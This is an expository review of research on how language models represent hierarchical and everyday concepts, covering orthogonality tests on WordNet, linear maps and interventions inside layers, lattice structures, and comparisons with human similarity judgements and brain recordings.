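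Angles between a model's raw vectors are partly arbitrary. Doubling the first number in every unembedding vector and halving the first number in every context vector would change many of the angles, but every token would keep its score because the products would stay the same. To choose one set of angles, Park and colleagues rescale the unembedding vectors so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, which is called whitening. Nava and Wyart later used whitening in their tests on Gemma.

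### A parent plus a refinement

Suppose the vector for "animal" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "bird" is (1, 1, 0) and the one for "fish" is (1, −1, 0). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (0, 1, 0). Multiplying each number in this difference by the matching number in "animal" and adding the products gives 0, so the two vectors are at right angles. Subtracting "animal" from "fish" leaves (0, −1, 0), which is also at right angles to "animal". The vector for each narrower concept is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a difference at right angles to it.

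The next table adds invented unembedding vectors for four words and multiplies each by the three concept vectors.

| Word | Vector | Product with animal | Product with bird | Product with fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 1, 0.4) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| thrush | (1, 1, −0.4) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| trout | (1, −1, 0.2) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| hammer | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the "animal" vector to the context raises the scores of robin, thrush and trout by 1 and doesn't change the hammer's. Each animal becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to the hammer, and the odds between robin and trout stay the same. The right angle is necessary to keep those odds the same. If the "animal" vector leaned slightly towards birds, say (1, 0.2, 0), adding it would raise robin's score by 1.2 and trout's by only 0.8, making birds more likely relative to fish.

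Park and colleagues prove that the same reasoning holds in general, as long as vectors that meet their definition exist. The difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's vector is at right angles to the parent's vector, and so is the difference between the vectors of two children, such as "bird" and "fish". The step from "organism" to "animal" is also at right angles to the step from "animal" to "bird".

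Park and colleagues also prove that in the ideal case every word in a category has the same product with the category's vector, as robin and thrush do in the table. By this measure, a penguin would be as much a bird as a robin. They don't expect real training to reach this ideal, and predict that the products will scatter around the ideal value.

A language model represents a set of alternatives, such as the kinds of animal, as a shape (a polytope) with one corner for each alternative. Two alternatives, such as bird and fish, are the ends of a line segment at right angles to the direction for "animal". Three form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. A full hierarchy would have one such shape at every branching point, each at right angles to those above it.

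### The test on WordNet

To test whether real models come close to this, Park and colleagues took every WordNet category with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, a base model, which gave them 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. For each category, they looked for the direction whose product with the category's word vectors is large and varies little from word to word. They estimated each direction from 70 per cent of the category's words and tested it on the other 30 per cent.

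The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. In most categories, members that were not used to find the category's direction averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for these unseen members fell to about 0. The directions therefore capture something that the words of a category share, beyond the particular words used to find them.

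The cosine similarity between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to 0 across the hierarchy, as predicted, which means the two were nearly at right angles. Results for the noun categories in Llama 3 8B were similar. But the right angles depended on whitening, and when Park and colleagues left it out for Gemma, the cosines moved well away from 0.

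They also calculated how adding a direction would change Gemma's predictions. Adding the step from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log odds between a mammal word and a reptile word changed by only −0.06 on average. The contrast was similar for two other pairs of levels, such as the split between scientist and contestant above the split between athlete and player.

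Individual word pairs varied around these averages. The change for mammals and reptiles had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds between two particular words could easily shift by a factor of three. The calculation is also not fully independent of the geometry, because the change in log odds is the product of the added vector with the difference between two words' vectors, whatever text the model has read. The directions were also determined partly from the same words used in this test. The test confirms that the vectors have the predicted shape at the output, but doesn't show that the model's earlier layers use it.

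### Would meaningless categories pass too?

Critics of the result argue that right angles are expected by chance in a space this large. Two random vectors of 2,048 numbers have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so nearly all such pairs are close to perpendicular. Whitening adds to the effect. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening would make practically all the token vectors perpendicular to each other, and any invented hierarchy would fit the theory. Gemma has far fewer dimensions than tokens, but it may come close enough for many invented hierarchies to fit approximately. The polytopes are even less surprising, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

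Even meaningless categories can produce a right angle between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. Suppose the words "invoice", "gravel", "flute" and "Tuesday" have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. The first two words form a child category, all four form its parent, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The child is then (½, ½, 0, 0) and the parent is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The child minus the parent is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and the dot product of this difference with the parent is 0. The right angle appears only because the child's words also belong to the parent.

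Park and colleagues found this problem themselves. When they shuffled the vectors so that a category's words had nothing in common, the child-minus-parent test still gave cosines close to 0, as long as they used all the words. They give a proof similar to the example, using averages in place of their own, slightly different estimator.

The first control replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, which moved the cosines far from 0, so high dimension alone can't produce the result. If a child and an unrelated concept are at right angles, subtracting the concept from the child always leaves a vector that points partly away from the concept. But a random parent usually doesn't contain the child's words either, so this control can't rule out shared words as the explanation.

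In the second, better control, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 per cent of the words for each category, so some of a child category's words were missing from its parent's sample. In the small example, leaving "invoice" out of the parent's average changes the cosine from 0 to −0.41. The cosines fell to around −0.2 with Gemma's shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 with the real ones. Park and colleagues conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

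That is partly right, but any coherent set of categories would produce some of this result. Suppose the subcategories of "animal" divide up its words without overlap. The average of all the animal words is then the average of the subcategories, weighted by size, so the differences between the subcategories and "animal" cancel out. Some of these differences may point partly towards "animal" and others partly away from it, but on average they must be at right angles to it. If the words in each category are alike, drawing 70 per cent of them hardly changes this, because any large sample has nearly the same average. The control therefore shows that WordNet's categories are coherent in Gemma. It also adds evidence about the hierarchy, because the differences for individual subcategories stay close to a right angle, which the averaging does not require.

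Better evidence for a hierarchy comes from sibling concepts, such as "bird" and "mammal", because they share no words. If their vectors both contain the vector for "animal", they should be similar. In Gemma they were, and across the noun categories, concepts closer together in WordNet tended to have more similar vectors. With shuffled vectors, parents and children still looked similar because of their shared words, but siblings were almost at right angles.

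These results do not require a mechanism specific to language models. The vectors that Nava and Wyart built from their co-occurrence curve also passed the child-minus-parent test, with the same estimator and the same 70 per cent samples, and random parents again moved the cosines away from 0. The directions also picked out words that had not been used to find them. Because these vectors were not trained and had no function, passing the test cannot show that a model has arranged its concepts for some purpose.

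The right angles in the co-occurrence vectors were only approximate, even though the curve contained no noise. This supports Nava and Wyart's view that exact right angles are an idealisation. It doesn't contradict Park and colleagues' theorem, which describes what such vectors would look like if they existed but doesn't cover how training produces them. To find out whether a model uses a hierarchy, researchers have to intervene on its vectors and see whether its answers change.

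### Inside the layers

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) does this in the layers below the output. It also covers names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which Park and colleagues' method excludes because an unembedding vector belongs to a single token. Its hierarchies cover places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, so some links are "part of", as with Osaka and Japan, and others are "is a", as with Babe Ruth and baseball player.

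One method fits a linear map from the vector for a child concept, such as "Osaka", to the vector for its parent, "Japan". A linear map multiplies a vector by a fixed table of numbers and adds a fixed vector. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", the method takes the child's vector from the last token of "Osaka" in one layer and the parent's vector from a later layer. It estimates the map by measuring how small changes to the child's vector affect the parent's and averaging the result over many examples. Running the map backwards from each parent then gives a prototype vector for its children, such as a vector for "part of Japan".

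Each level of each hierarchy has its own map. Sakata and colleagues fitted the maps on some branches, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. They kept only the links that the model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, so the results concern how a model encodes those links, not how many it gets right.

The first measure is how often the nearest prototype belongs to the right parent. The second comes from an intervention. For the prompt "Paris is part of", the researchers subtract France's prototype from the vector for Paris, add Germany's, and check whether Germany becomes more probable than France. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, alongside those for a simpler method that uses the average of a parent's known children as the prototype.

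| Domain | Right parent: linear map | Right parent: average | Answer changed: linear map | Answer changed: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 41% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% | 10% |
| Organisations | 93% | 35% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% | 18% |

The intervention made the model treat Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but it failed to make the model treat LeBron James as a tennis player. It changed the answer in more than half of the cases in four domains, which is much stronger evidence than a pattern of angles because the edit affects what the model predicts. The averages often identified the right parent but rarely changed the answer, so a vector that resembles a category's members isn't necessarily one the model uses.

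Comparing models also reveals a gap between finding information and showing that the model uses it. On links that all four tested models knew, the maps for Qwen3 14B found the right parent for 80 per cent of the organisms but changed the answer for only 12 per cent. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90 and 65 per cent. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information behind Qwen3 14B's answers may not be linear. Both families include base and further-trained models, so these results may not be due to next-token prediction alone.

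The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues limited them to between 150 and 250 dimensions, out of several thousand. A map from one domain often led to the right parent concepts in another, but adding its vectors usually did not change the model's answers there. This suggests that the directions that affect predictions differ between domains such as places and people.

Sakata and colleagues argue that the arrangements nevertheless have similar shapes. They compared the clouds of prototypes using a topological method that doesn't require matching individual points. The average distance was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of ordinary nouns. But only the prototypes had passed through the learned maps, which may explain part of the difference.

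Each level has its own map, so the levels can contradict each other. In one test, the maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia. In another, they correctly classed dolphins as cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but then classed cetaceans as fish. The maps recover a set of links, many of them correct, that may not form a consistent hierarchy.

Inside the layers, a word's vector also depends on its context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how the vectors of about 1,000 words moved in 23 base models when a neutral prompt was replaced with one about, for instance, the words' category or sensory properties. The vectors moved in different directions. The largest component explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the movement, but would have explained nearly all of it if context shifted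 every word the same way. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones. A single vector for "bird" is therefore a simplification in these layers, even though the relations between concepts were similar from model to model.

### Directions that overlap

The theory predicts right angles for properties that vary independently or belong to different levels, but many properties do neither. For example, people tend to think of beautiful things as soft, although nothing in the meaning of either word requires it.

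Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared where models and people place words on scales such as soft to hard. The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 Americans covering 360 words, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. For 32 of these scales, they built a direction in a middle layer of two Llama models by averaging the differences between the words in ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible". Words' positions along these directions correlated with their human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

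When people in the survey gave similar ratings on two scales, the directions for those scales also had a high cosine similarity. If all 32 directions had been at right angles, the first three principal components would have explained about 9 per cent of their variance. They explained more than 45 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model. In psychological surveys, too, a few dimensions, such as good to bad, account for most of the differences in ratings.

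The overlaps affect what the models produce. Kozlowski and Boutyline added the direction for one scale to a word's vector, then asked the model about a different scale. For instance, they pushed "piano" towards beautiful and asked whether it was soft or hard. The more closely the two directions aligned, the more the answer shifted. These shifts were much smaller in the larger model, but so were the effects on the scale the researchers meant to change.

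Kozlowski and Boutyline's result seems to conflict with the right angles that Park and colleagues found, but the two studies used different measures. Park and colleagues whitened the output vectors and compared levels of a hierarchy, and the right angles disappeared without the whitening. Kozlowski and Boutyline measured ordinary cosines between everyday associations in a middle layer. A claim that a model's concepts are at right angles is therefore incomplete without the layer, the kind of concept and how the angles were measured.

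Overlap is also a problem for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find features without choosing the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of the features correspond to things a person can name. Park and colleagues point out that features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would overlap heavily, which could make them hard to separate. In the three-number example, "animal" and "bird" have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

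Training an autoencoder to use few features could make this worse. Since the vector for "bird" already contains the one for "animal", the autoencoder can describe a robin with "bird" alone. An apparent "animal" feature might then stay off for birds, and a reader of the active features would conclude that the model had not represented the robin as an animal. Park and colleagues suggest a list of features for "animal" and the refinements that turn it into "bird" or "mammal". Each refinement would be at right angles to "animal", and describing a robin would take "animal" and one refinement.

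### Is a tree the right shape?

A knife is both cutlery and a weapon, but a tree can't represent both facts because each concept in it has only one parent. Some WordNet categories have several parents, but Park and colleagues used only one parent for each child in their test. Nava and Wyart first reduced WordNet to a tree, and every item in Sakata and colleagues' data had a single parent. These studies show that models fit a tree reasonably well when the data already form one.

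The geometry allows a concept to have more than one parent. Suppose "cutlery" is (1, 0, 0), "weapon" is (0, 1, 0) and "knife" is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting "cutlery" from "knife" leaves (0, 1, 1), which is at right angles to "cutlery". Subtracting "weapon" from "knife" leaves (1, 0, 1), which is at right angles to "weapon", so "knife" passes the test with both parents.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a structure that includes such cases from the start. The paper defines a concept by both its attributes and its members. Suppose forks and knives are used at the table, and knives and swords are used in combat. These two attributes produce four concepts.

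| Attributes required | Members |
|---|---|
| none | fork, knife, sword |
| used at the table | fork, knife |
| used in combat | knife, sword |
| both | knife |

Adding an attribute can only reduce the membership, so the concepts form levels, with the knife below both middle concepts. Mathematicians call this a lattice. Any two concepts have a closest concept above them that covers both and a closest one below them that contains the members they share.

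In a model, each attribute would be a direction with a cut-off, and a word would have the attribute if it lies far enough along the direction. An attribute then covers one side of the space, and a concept covers the region where the sides for all its attributes overlap. Xiong proves that these regions form a lattice, but this is a standard result that holds for any table of objects and attributes, including a random one. The proof therefore doesn't settle the important question of whether a model's vectors produce the right table.

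To test this, Xiong took words for animals, plants, food, events and types of cognition from WordNet, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o list attributes for each domain and decide which words had them. Xiong then looked for matching directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Recovering the attributes gave F1 scores between 70 and 83, compared with 45 to 50 for random directions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a method makes false claims or misses true ones. Because GPT-4o is also a language model, these scores partly measure whether language models agree with each other.

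Xiong then predicted "is a" links by checking the degree to which one concept has the attributes that matter for another, and compared the predictions with WordNet. For Llama, scores ranged from 68 for events to 77 for animals. A simpler baseline that used category averages scored between 56 and 67. The attribute method did better in every case except plants in Mistral, where it scored 57 and the baseline scored 61.

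These scores still don't show that models handle the knife correctly, because most of the links would also fit in a tree. Xiong's method for finding what two concepts share tests this more directly. On 200 pairs per domain that had both a common ancestor and a common descendant in WordNet, it ranked the right answers higher than the baselines did. But the printed examples are less convincing. For "dog" and "wolf" the top results included puppy, terrier and beagle, and for "horse" and "zebra" they included pony and stallion, all of which are kinds of the first animal but not the second.

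Hampton's students judged that a car seat is a chair but not furniture, which a strict lattice would also rule out. If chairs have every attribute of furniture and car seats have every attribute of chairs, car seats must be furniture. But Xiong scores "is a" links by degree, so a car seat could score high as a chair and low as furniture even if chairs scored high as furniture. Testing this would require comparing the scores with human judgements, and Xiong compared them only with WordNet, where such cases cannot occur.

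## Do language models group objects the way people do?

Most of the evidence for a hierarchy inside language models comes from comparisons with WordNet. Two large studies instead compared models with the human judgements in THINGS. Xu and colleagues tested only base models, while the other study tested models that their developers had trained further, one of them on images.

### Naming things from descriptions

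Xu and colleagues also used their descriptions of objects for a reverse dictionary test, in which the model had to name an object from its description. They showed Llama 3 70B, the larger of their two main models, some descriptions paired with the right words, then gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the examples from a fifth of the objects and tested the model on the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the object's name or a listed synonym.

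The model named 79.5 per cent of the objects correctly when given one example and 89.5 per cent when given 24. Further examples barely helped. On a wider set of 21,402 concepts from WordNet, which included verbs and abstract words, it got 71.6 per cent right.

To test whether the model was merely copying from the prompt, the researchers added a misleading example that paired the description they were about to ask about with a wrong label, such as a random capital letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word. Its answer therefore depends on what the other examples have in common, even when the prompt contains an exact match to copy. The smaller Llama 3 8B was worse at ignoring the wrong label, particularly when it was a meaningless letter or string.

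The task depends less on grammar than one might expect. Llama 3 70B still named 77.5 per cent of the objects when all the words of each description were in random order. Xu and colleagues take the 12-point drop as evidence that the model is sensitive to sentence structure. That seems right, but the words alone evidently carry most of the information, since "round", "glowing", "night" and "sky" suggest the moon in any order.

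### Agreement between prompts and between models

The examples in the prompt could also have changed how the model related the objects. To check, Xu and colleagues measured the similarities between objects for each number of examples and correlated them with the similarities from 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. After a couple of dozen examples, then, the relations between objects hardly depend on which examples the model has read.

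This is compatible with Hu, Niu and Varma's finding that a word's vector changes with the topic of the prompt, because a similarity table records only the relations between vectors, which can stay the same even when every vector changes. But this stability only measures the model's consistency with itself, so a model that always placed whales next to submarines could also score 0.97.

Xu and colleagues then compared 67 models. Models that named more than 70 per cent of the objects correctly had similar tables, while the tables of models that scored below 50 per cent differed from these and from one another. The closer a model's table was to that of Llama 3 70B, the better it did on standard tests of language understanding and reasoning (rank correlation 0.83). The researchers conclude that training on language leads capable models towards a shared structure of concepts, and that this structure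 predicts how well they perform.

The correlation doesn't show that the structure causes the performance. Larger models tend to be better at most things, and among these models, size had a rank correlation of 0.92 with success at naming objects. Llama 3 70B was among the largest and best models, so others may resemble it mostly because they are also large and well trained. A better test would compare models with the same size and training but different concept structures.

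*Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard, 2023) made an early claim of convergence. It compared vectors from 21 models with vectors computed from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It used 16,000 words to find the rotation that best fitted each model's vectors to the Wikidata ones, then applied that rotation to 4,000 other words. For the best model, more than 60 per cent of these words had their Wikidata counterpart among the 50 nearest vectors, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. Most of the models were base decoders from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, and the larger models generally fitted better.

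Christiansen and colleagues call this organisation human-like because Wikidata records collective human knowledge. But Wikidata has the same weakness as WordNet when used as a stand-in for people, and the comparison included no human judgements of similarity.

### Categories and similarity ratings

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's vectors could recover the category labels in THINGS, such as animals, food and clothing. They removed one object at a time, averaged the vectors of the remaining members of each category, and assigned the object to the category with the nearest average. With vectors from 24 examples, this put 90.6 per cent of the objects in the right category. The figure was 77.9 per cent for FastText, a set of static word vectors, and 85.1 per cent for DeConf, which combines word2vec with WordNet to give each sense of a word its own vector.

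The average of a category's members works like a prototype. When Xu and colleagues compared each object with individual category members, they got 87.5 per cent right, compared with 90.9 per cent when they used averages under the same conditions. This difference can't show how the model classifies things, because the researchers did the averaging and the comparing.

The test was also easier than ordinary categorisation, because the researchers excluded categories with fewer than ten members and objects that belong to several categories. This left 23 of the 53 categories and 962 objects.

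The comparison also can't separate what the language model learned in training from what it gets from the definition in its input. Dictionary definitions often state the category, so a description of an owl is likely to include the word "bird". The language model processes this description just before it produces the vector, whereas FastText has only the word, so part of the language model's lead over FastText may come from the definition. DeConf, which draws on an expert database, scores closer to the language model than FastText does.

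Llama 3 70B's advantage is clearer on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than association. Its similarities correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, 0.51 for DeConf and 0.58 for BERT, whose vectors were averaged over many occurrences of each word. On another set, in which people rated how related two words are, FastText and Llama both reached about 0.75.

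The two sets of ratings show that static vectors place coffee near cup about as well as the language model does, but are much worse at distinguishing things that are alike from things that merely go together. The definitions may help the language model with this distinction too, since "cup" and "mug" are likely to have similar definitions.

People can also compare the same things in different ways, which a single similarity score doesn't capture. A cheetah ranks near the top of the animals for speed but only in the middle for size. Xu and colleagues used existing human ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size. They showed the model the two extremes, such as a whale and an ant for size, and asked it to rate each of the other animals. They also measured how far each animal's vector lay along the direction from ant to whale.

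The median correlation with the human ratings was 0.817, and it exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. The correlation was weakest for clothing by age. When the researchers removed the two extremes, the median fell only to 0.795, so a few obvious cases don't explain the result. GloVe, the best of the static vectors at this task, did worse on most combinations.

This shows that the model can order the same objects differently for different purposes. But the prompt asked for a size rating, and the researchers took the vector when the model was about to give one. The vector may therefore reflect that rating more than a lasting arrangement of animals by size.

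### The odd-one-out test

The results look weaker in the odd-one-out task. For each set of three objects, Xu and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair and counted the object outside the most similar pair as the model's choice. Choices based on Llama 3 70B's vectors matched 52.4 per cent of more than 450,000 human choices. With chance at 33.3 per cent and the human ceiling at 67.67 per cent, that is 56 per cent of the way from chance to the ceiling. The next table adds the same calculation for the static vectors.

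| Source of vectors | Human choices matched | Share of the range from chance to ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 52.4% | 56% |
| DeConf | 49.7% | 48% |
| FastText | 43.5% | 30% |

Llama 3 70B covers nearly twice as much of the range as FastText, but it leads DeConf by less than three points. DeConf, which combines word2vec with an expert database, therefore achieves much of the same improvement over ordinary word vectors.

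The vectors recover nine categories out of ten but fall far short here, partly because three objects picked at random often come from three different categories. For example, knowing the categories of a sock, a cactus and an accordion doesn't settle the choice. People have to look for something that two of them share.

To find out what people had based their choices on, Xu and colleagues used an earlier analysis of those choices. It gives each object a score on 66 dimensions, most of which have an obvious theme, such as animals or the colour red. The scores are zero or higher, and most are close to zero. Multiplying two objects' scores on each dimension and adding the products gives their similarity. Here is an invented example with three dimensions.

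| Object | Animal | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| ladybird | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| beetle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| strawberry | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The similarity is 4 for ladybird and beetle, 1 for ladybird and strawberry, and 0 for beetle and strawberry. When these numbers are converted to probabilities the way a language model's scores are, the ladybird and the beetle have a 94 per cent chance of being the pair that stays together, so the strawberry is the odd one out.

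Deleting a dimension shows how much the choice depends on it. Deleting "animal" lowers the chance that the strawberry is the odd one out to 21 per cent, while deleting "red" raises it slightly, to 96 per cent, so "animal" matters most to this choice. Xu and colleagues used this method to find the most important dimension for each human choice, then counted how often the language model disagreed with the person.

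The seven dimensions with the highest failure rates were all colours, including yellow, green and white. Texture and shape came next. The model's vectors captured what kind of thing an object is and what people use it for much better. Colour may be hard to learn from text, but people also saw the objects' colours in photographs, and a definition doesn't have to mention colour.

### Four million choices by chatbots

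Researchers can also ask a model the odd-one-out questions directly, which works even when a company doesn't publish its model's vectors. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 on the 4.7 million sets of three objects that people had already judged, about 0.44 per cent of all possible sets. ChatGPT was given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini was given the pictures.

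OpenAI and Google had each trained their model beyond next-token prediction, and Gemini had also learned from images, so the results don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

Du and colleagues reduced each model's choices to dimensions with the same method used earlier for human choices. They kept 66 dimensions for each model because the human analysis had 66, so the matching number is not a finding. However, the fit leveled off at around 60 dimensions for both models and for people.

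Each set of dimensions predicted further choices from its own source, with an accuracy of 56.7 per cent for ChatGPT, 63.4 per cent for Gemini and 64.1 per cent for people. These figures do not measure how often the models agreed with people. The highest achievable accuracy also differed, because the models and the people were not equally consistent. The dimensions covered about 74 per cent of the range from chance to this ceiling for each model and 91 per cent for people, so a short list of properties summarises people's choices better than the models'.

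Ten of the researchers looked at the objects that scored highest on each of the models' dimensions and suggested labels. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. ChatGPT made some finer distinctions, with separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for fruit and vegetables. It had no dimensions like the human ones for white, red, black or tubular things. In one example, people based their choice on redness, while ChatGPT based its choice on which objects were protective.

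How many of the models' dimensions match human ones depends on the correlation required. With a minimum of 0.4, 31 of ChatGPT's dimensions (about half) and 42 of Gemini's (nearly two-thirds) matched a human one. Du and colleagues also report that people and both models shared 38 dimensions, but for that count they accepted any correlation above 0.2. At 0.2, one dimension accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in the other, so the 0.4 minimum is a fairer test of whether dimensions are reasonably close.

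The number of dimensions behind each judgement also differed. To predict choices almost as accurately as with the full set of dimensions, the researchers needed 7 to 13 per object for people, but only 3 to 8 for ChatGPT and 2 to 10 for Gemini. People seem to consider more properties of an object, including how it looks.

### Does training on images help?

Gemini's dimensions were closer to people's than ChatGPT's were. Some of Gemini's dimensions concerned shape, texture and arrangement, such as "grainy" or "stacked", but even Gemini had no dimension for red or black. If training on images produced Gemini's advantage, it removed only part of the difference between the model and people.

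The comparison can't establish that training caused the gap, though. Gemini was given the same pictures as the people, while ChatGPT was given only written descriptions. According to Du and colleagues, ChatGPT's choices came closer to human ones when the descriptions covered the particular picture, including details such as colour and texture. Some of the gap therefore comes from the information the models had when they answered. The two models also came from different companies and differed in many ways besides their use of images.

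The image-trained model, Gemini, was less human-like than ChatGPT in one respect, sorting objects into categories. Du and colleagues used the 66 dimensions to sort 1,112 objects into 18 categories. The dimensions from human choices put 87.1 per cent of the objects in the right category, ChatGPT's put 83.4 per cent and Gemini's put 78.3 per cent. A model that gives more weight to appearance could well agree more often with people judging pictures and still be worse at separating categories such as tools and weapons.

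The base model's 90.6 per cent in the other study doesn't mean it categorises better than people. Xu and colleagues used a different selection of objects and categories, and the human figure comes from similarity judgements, not from people sorting the objects. A person might put a ladybird with a strawberry because both are red, and still know that the ladybird is an insect.

Du and colleagues also checked whether asking a model gives the same result as measuring its vectors, using 48 objects and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training. The similarity table from the model's answers had a correlation of 0.51 with the human table, and the one from its vectors had a correlation of 0.49. But the correlation between the model's own two tables was only 0.55, so a single figure for how human a model's concepts are depends on which method the researchers used.

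For Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images, the answers matched the human table much more closely than the vectors did (0.70 versus 0.42). But these vectors came from the part of the model that processes images, before its language part had any effect. The gap may be due more to that choice of vectors than to a general difference between asking a model and measuring its vectors.

### Predicting brain activity

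Similarity judgements involve a decision, and people might make it using a strategy that has little to do with how they normally think about objects. Brain recordings partly avoid this problem. The THINGS recordings, from three people, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Xu and colleagues averaged the responses to all the pictures of each object, with a mean of about twelve pictures per object.

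They then used the language model's vectors to predict the activity at each point in the brain. Each prediction was a weighted sum of the numbers in an object's vector. The researchers fitted the weights on some objects and tested them on others. The predictions were better than chance across much of the visual cortex in all three people, and especially good in areas that respond to particular kinds of things, such as faces, bodies and places. They were also better than chance in V1, an early visual area that responds to simple features such as edges.

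Static vectors can also predict brain activity, so it is useful to ask what the language model adds. Suppose its vectors explain 30 per cent of the variation at one point in the brain, another set explains 35 per cent, and the two sets together explain 40 per cent. The language model then adds 5 percentage points, the other set adds 10, and either could explain the remaining 25.

By this method, the language model explained a good deal that FastText did not, while FastText added very little of its own. The language model and the 66 dimensions from human choices were more evenly matched. In the higher visual areas, most of what either explained was shared by both. The human dimensions added more in early visual areas, where the language model's weakness on colour and texture would be expected to matter. The language model added a modest amount, mainly in the higher areas.

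Vectors from a model trained only on text predict how people's brains respond to pictures of objects that were not used to fit the weights, and they do so better than static word vectors. These results make it unlikely that the match with human judgements is just a quirk of the odd-one-out task.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models trained on language can infer some of the information that early visual areas process. The result in V1 doesn't show that the model has learned to see, because a simpler explanation would also account for it. Pictures of animals probably differ from pictures of tools in outline and texture, so vectors that merely distinguish animals from tools will predict some of the activity in V1.

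Fitting the weights also hides differences that affect similarity. Suppose two sets of vectors each have one number for whether a thing is alive and another for its size. In the first set, the number for being alive varies ten times as much as the number for size, and in the second set the reverse is true. A mouse is closer to an elephant in the first set and closer to a matchbox in the second. But both sets could predict the brain's response almost equally well, because large weights can make up for small numbers. A good prediction shows that the information is present, but not whether the brain and the model organise it in the same way.

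Du and colleagues found that fitting weights made the dimensions from ChatGPT, Gemini and people look much more alike in how well they matched brain activity. They used brain recordings of four other people, who had looked at photographs of scenes. When they compared tables of similarities, without fitting weights, ChatGPT's dimensions matched the recordings about 60 per cent as well as the human ones did, and Gemini's about 85 per cent as well. With fitted weights, ChatGPT's figure rose to 90 per cent and Gemini's came close to the human level.

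Their brain results also can't be credited to ChatGPT alone. Neither the people in the odd-one-out task nor the models had judged these scenes, so the researchers used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to estimate each photograph's scores on the 66 dimensions. CLIP processed the photographs themselves, and any visual information it picked up could have improved the scores labeled as ChatGPT's.

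### The same prediction from different structures

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) tested whether equal success at predicting brain activity implies the same organisation. They recorded the brain activity of one person telling eight stories in Mandarin, about an hour in all, and then of 22 people listening to the stories. They used magnetoencephalography, which detects the weak magnetic fields of brain activity and follows it far more closely in time than measurements of blood flow do.

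Twenty other people rated the 766 nouns and verbs in the stories on ten scales, including space, time, movement, animacy and emotion. The researchers also collected ratings from five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. All five had training beyond next-token prediction. The analysis used the models' ratings, not their internal vectors.

Hong and colleagues first estimated how the speaker's brain activity varied with the words' ratings, to isolate the part of the activity linked to each scale. They then tested how well this part predicted the listeners' activity, after controlling for the sound of the speech. If the speaker and listeners both represent a meaning, it should be detectable in the brain activity of both.

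Ratings from all five models predicted the listeners' activity better than random ratings of the same words did. They predicted it about as well as the human ratings did, with no significant difference between any of the six sources. With only 22 listeners, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but the models' ratings did not do much worse than the human ones.

The patterns behind these predictions differed between human and model ratings. For each source of ratings, Hong and colleagues looked at which pairs of brain regions and which time lags produced the match between speaker and listeners. A simple classifier that used both the region pairs and the lags could tell the human-based pattern from every model's, even for listeners it had not been trained on. The relationships among the scales also differed from the human pattern, most of all for animacy. Of the models' ratings,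 those for emotion overlapped least with what the human ratings explained.

Larger models came somewhat closer to people. The order of the five models by size accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in how closely their ratings matched the structure of human ratings, 21 per cent of the variation in how closely they matched the brain patterns, and 39 per cent of the variation in how much the models' ratings and the human ratings explained in common. All three trends were statistically significant.

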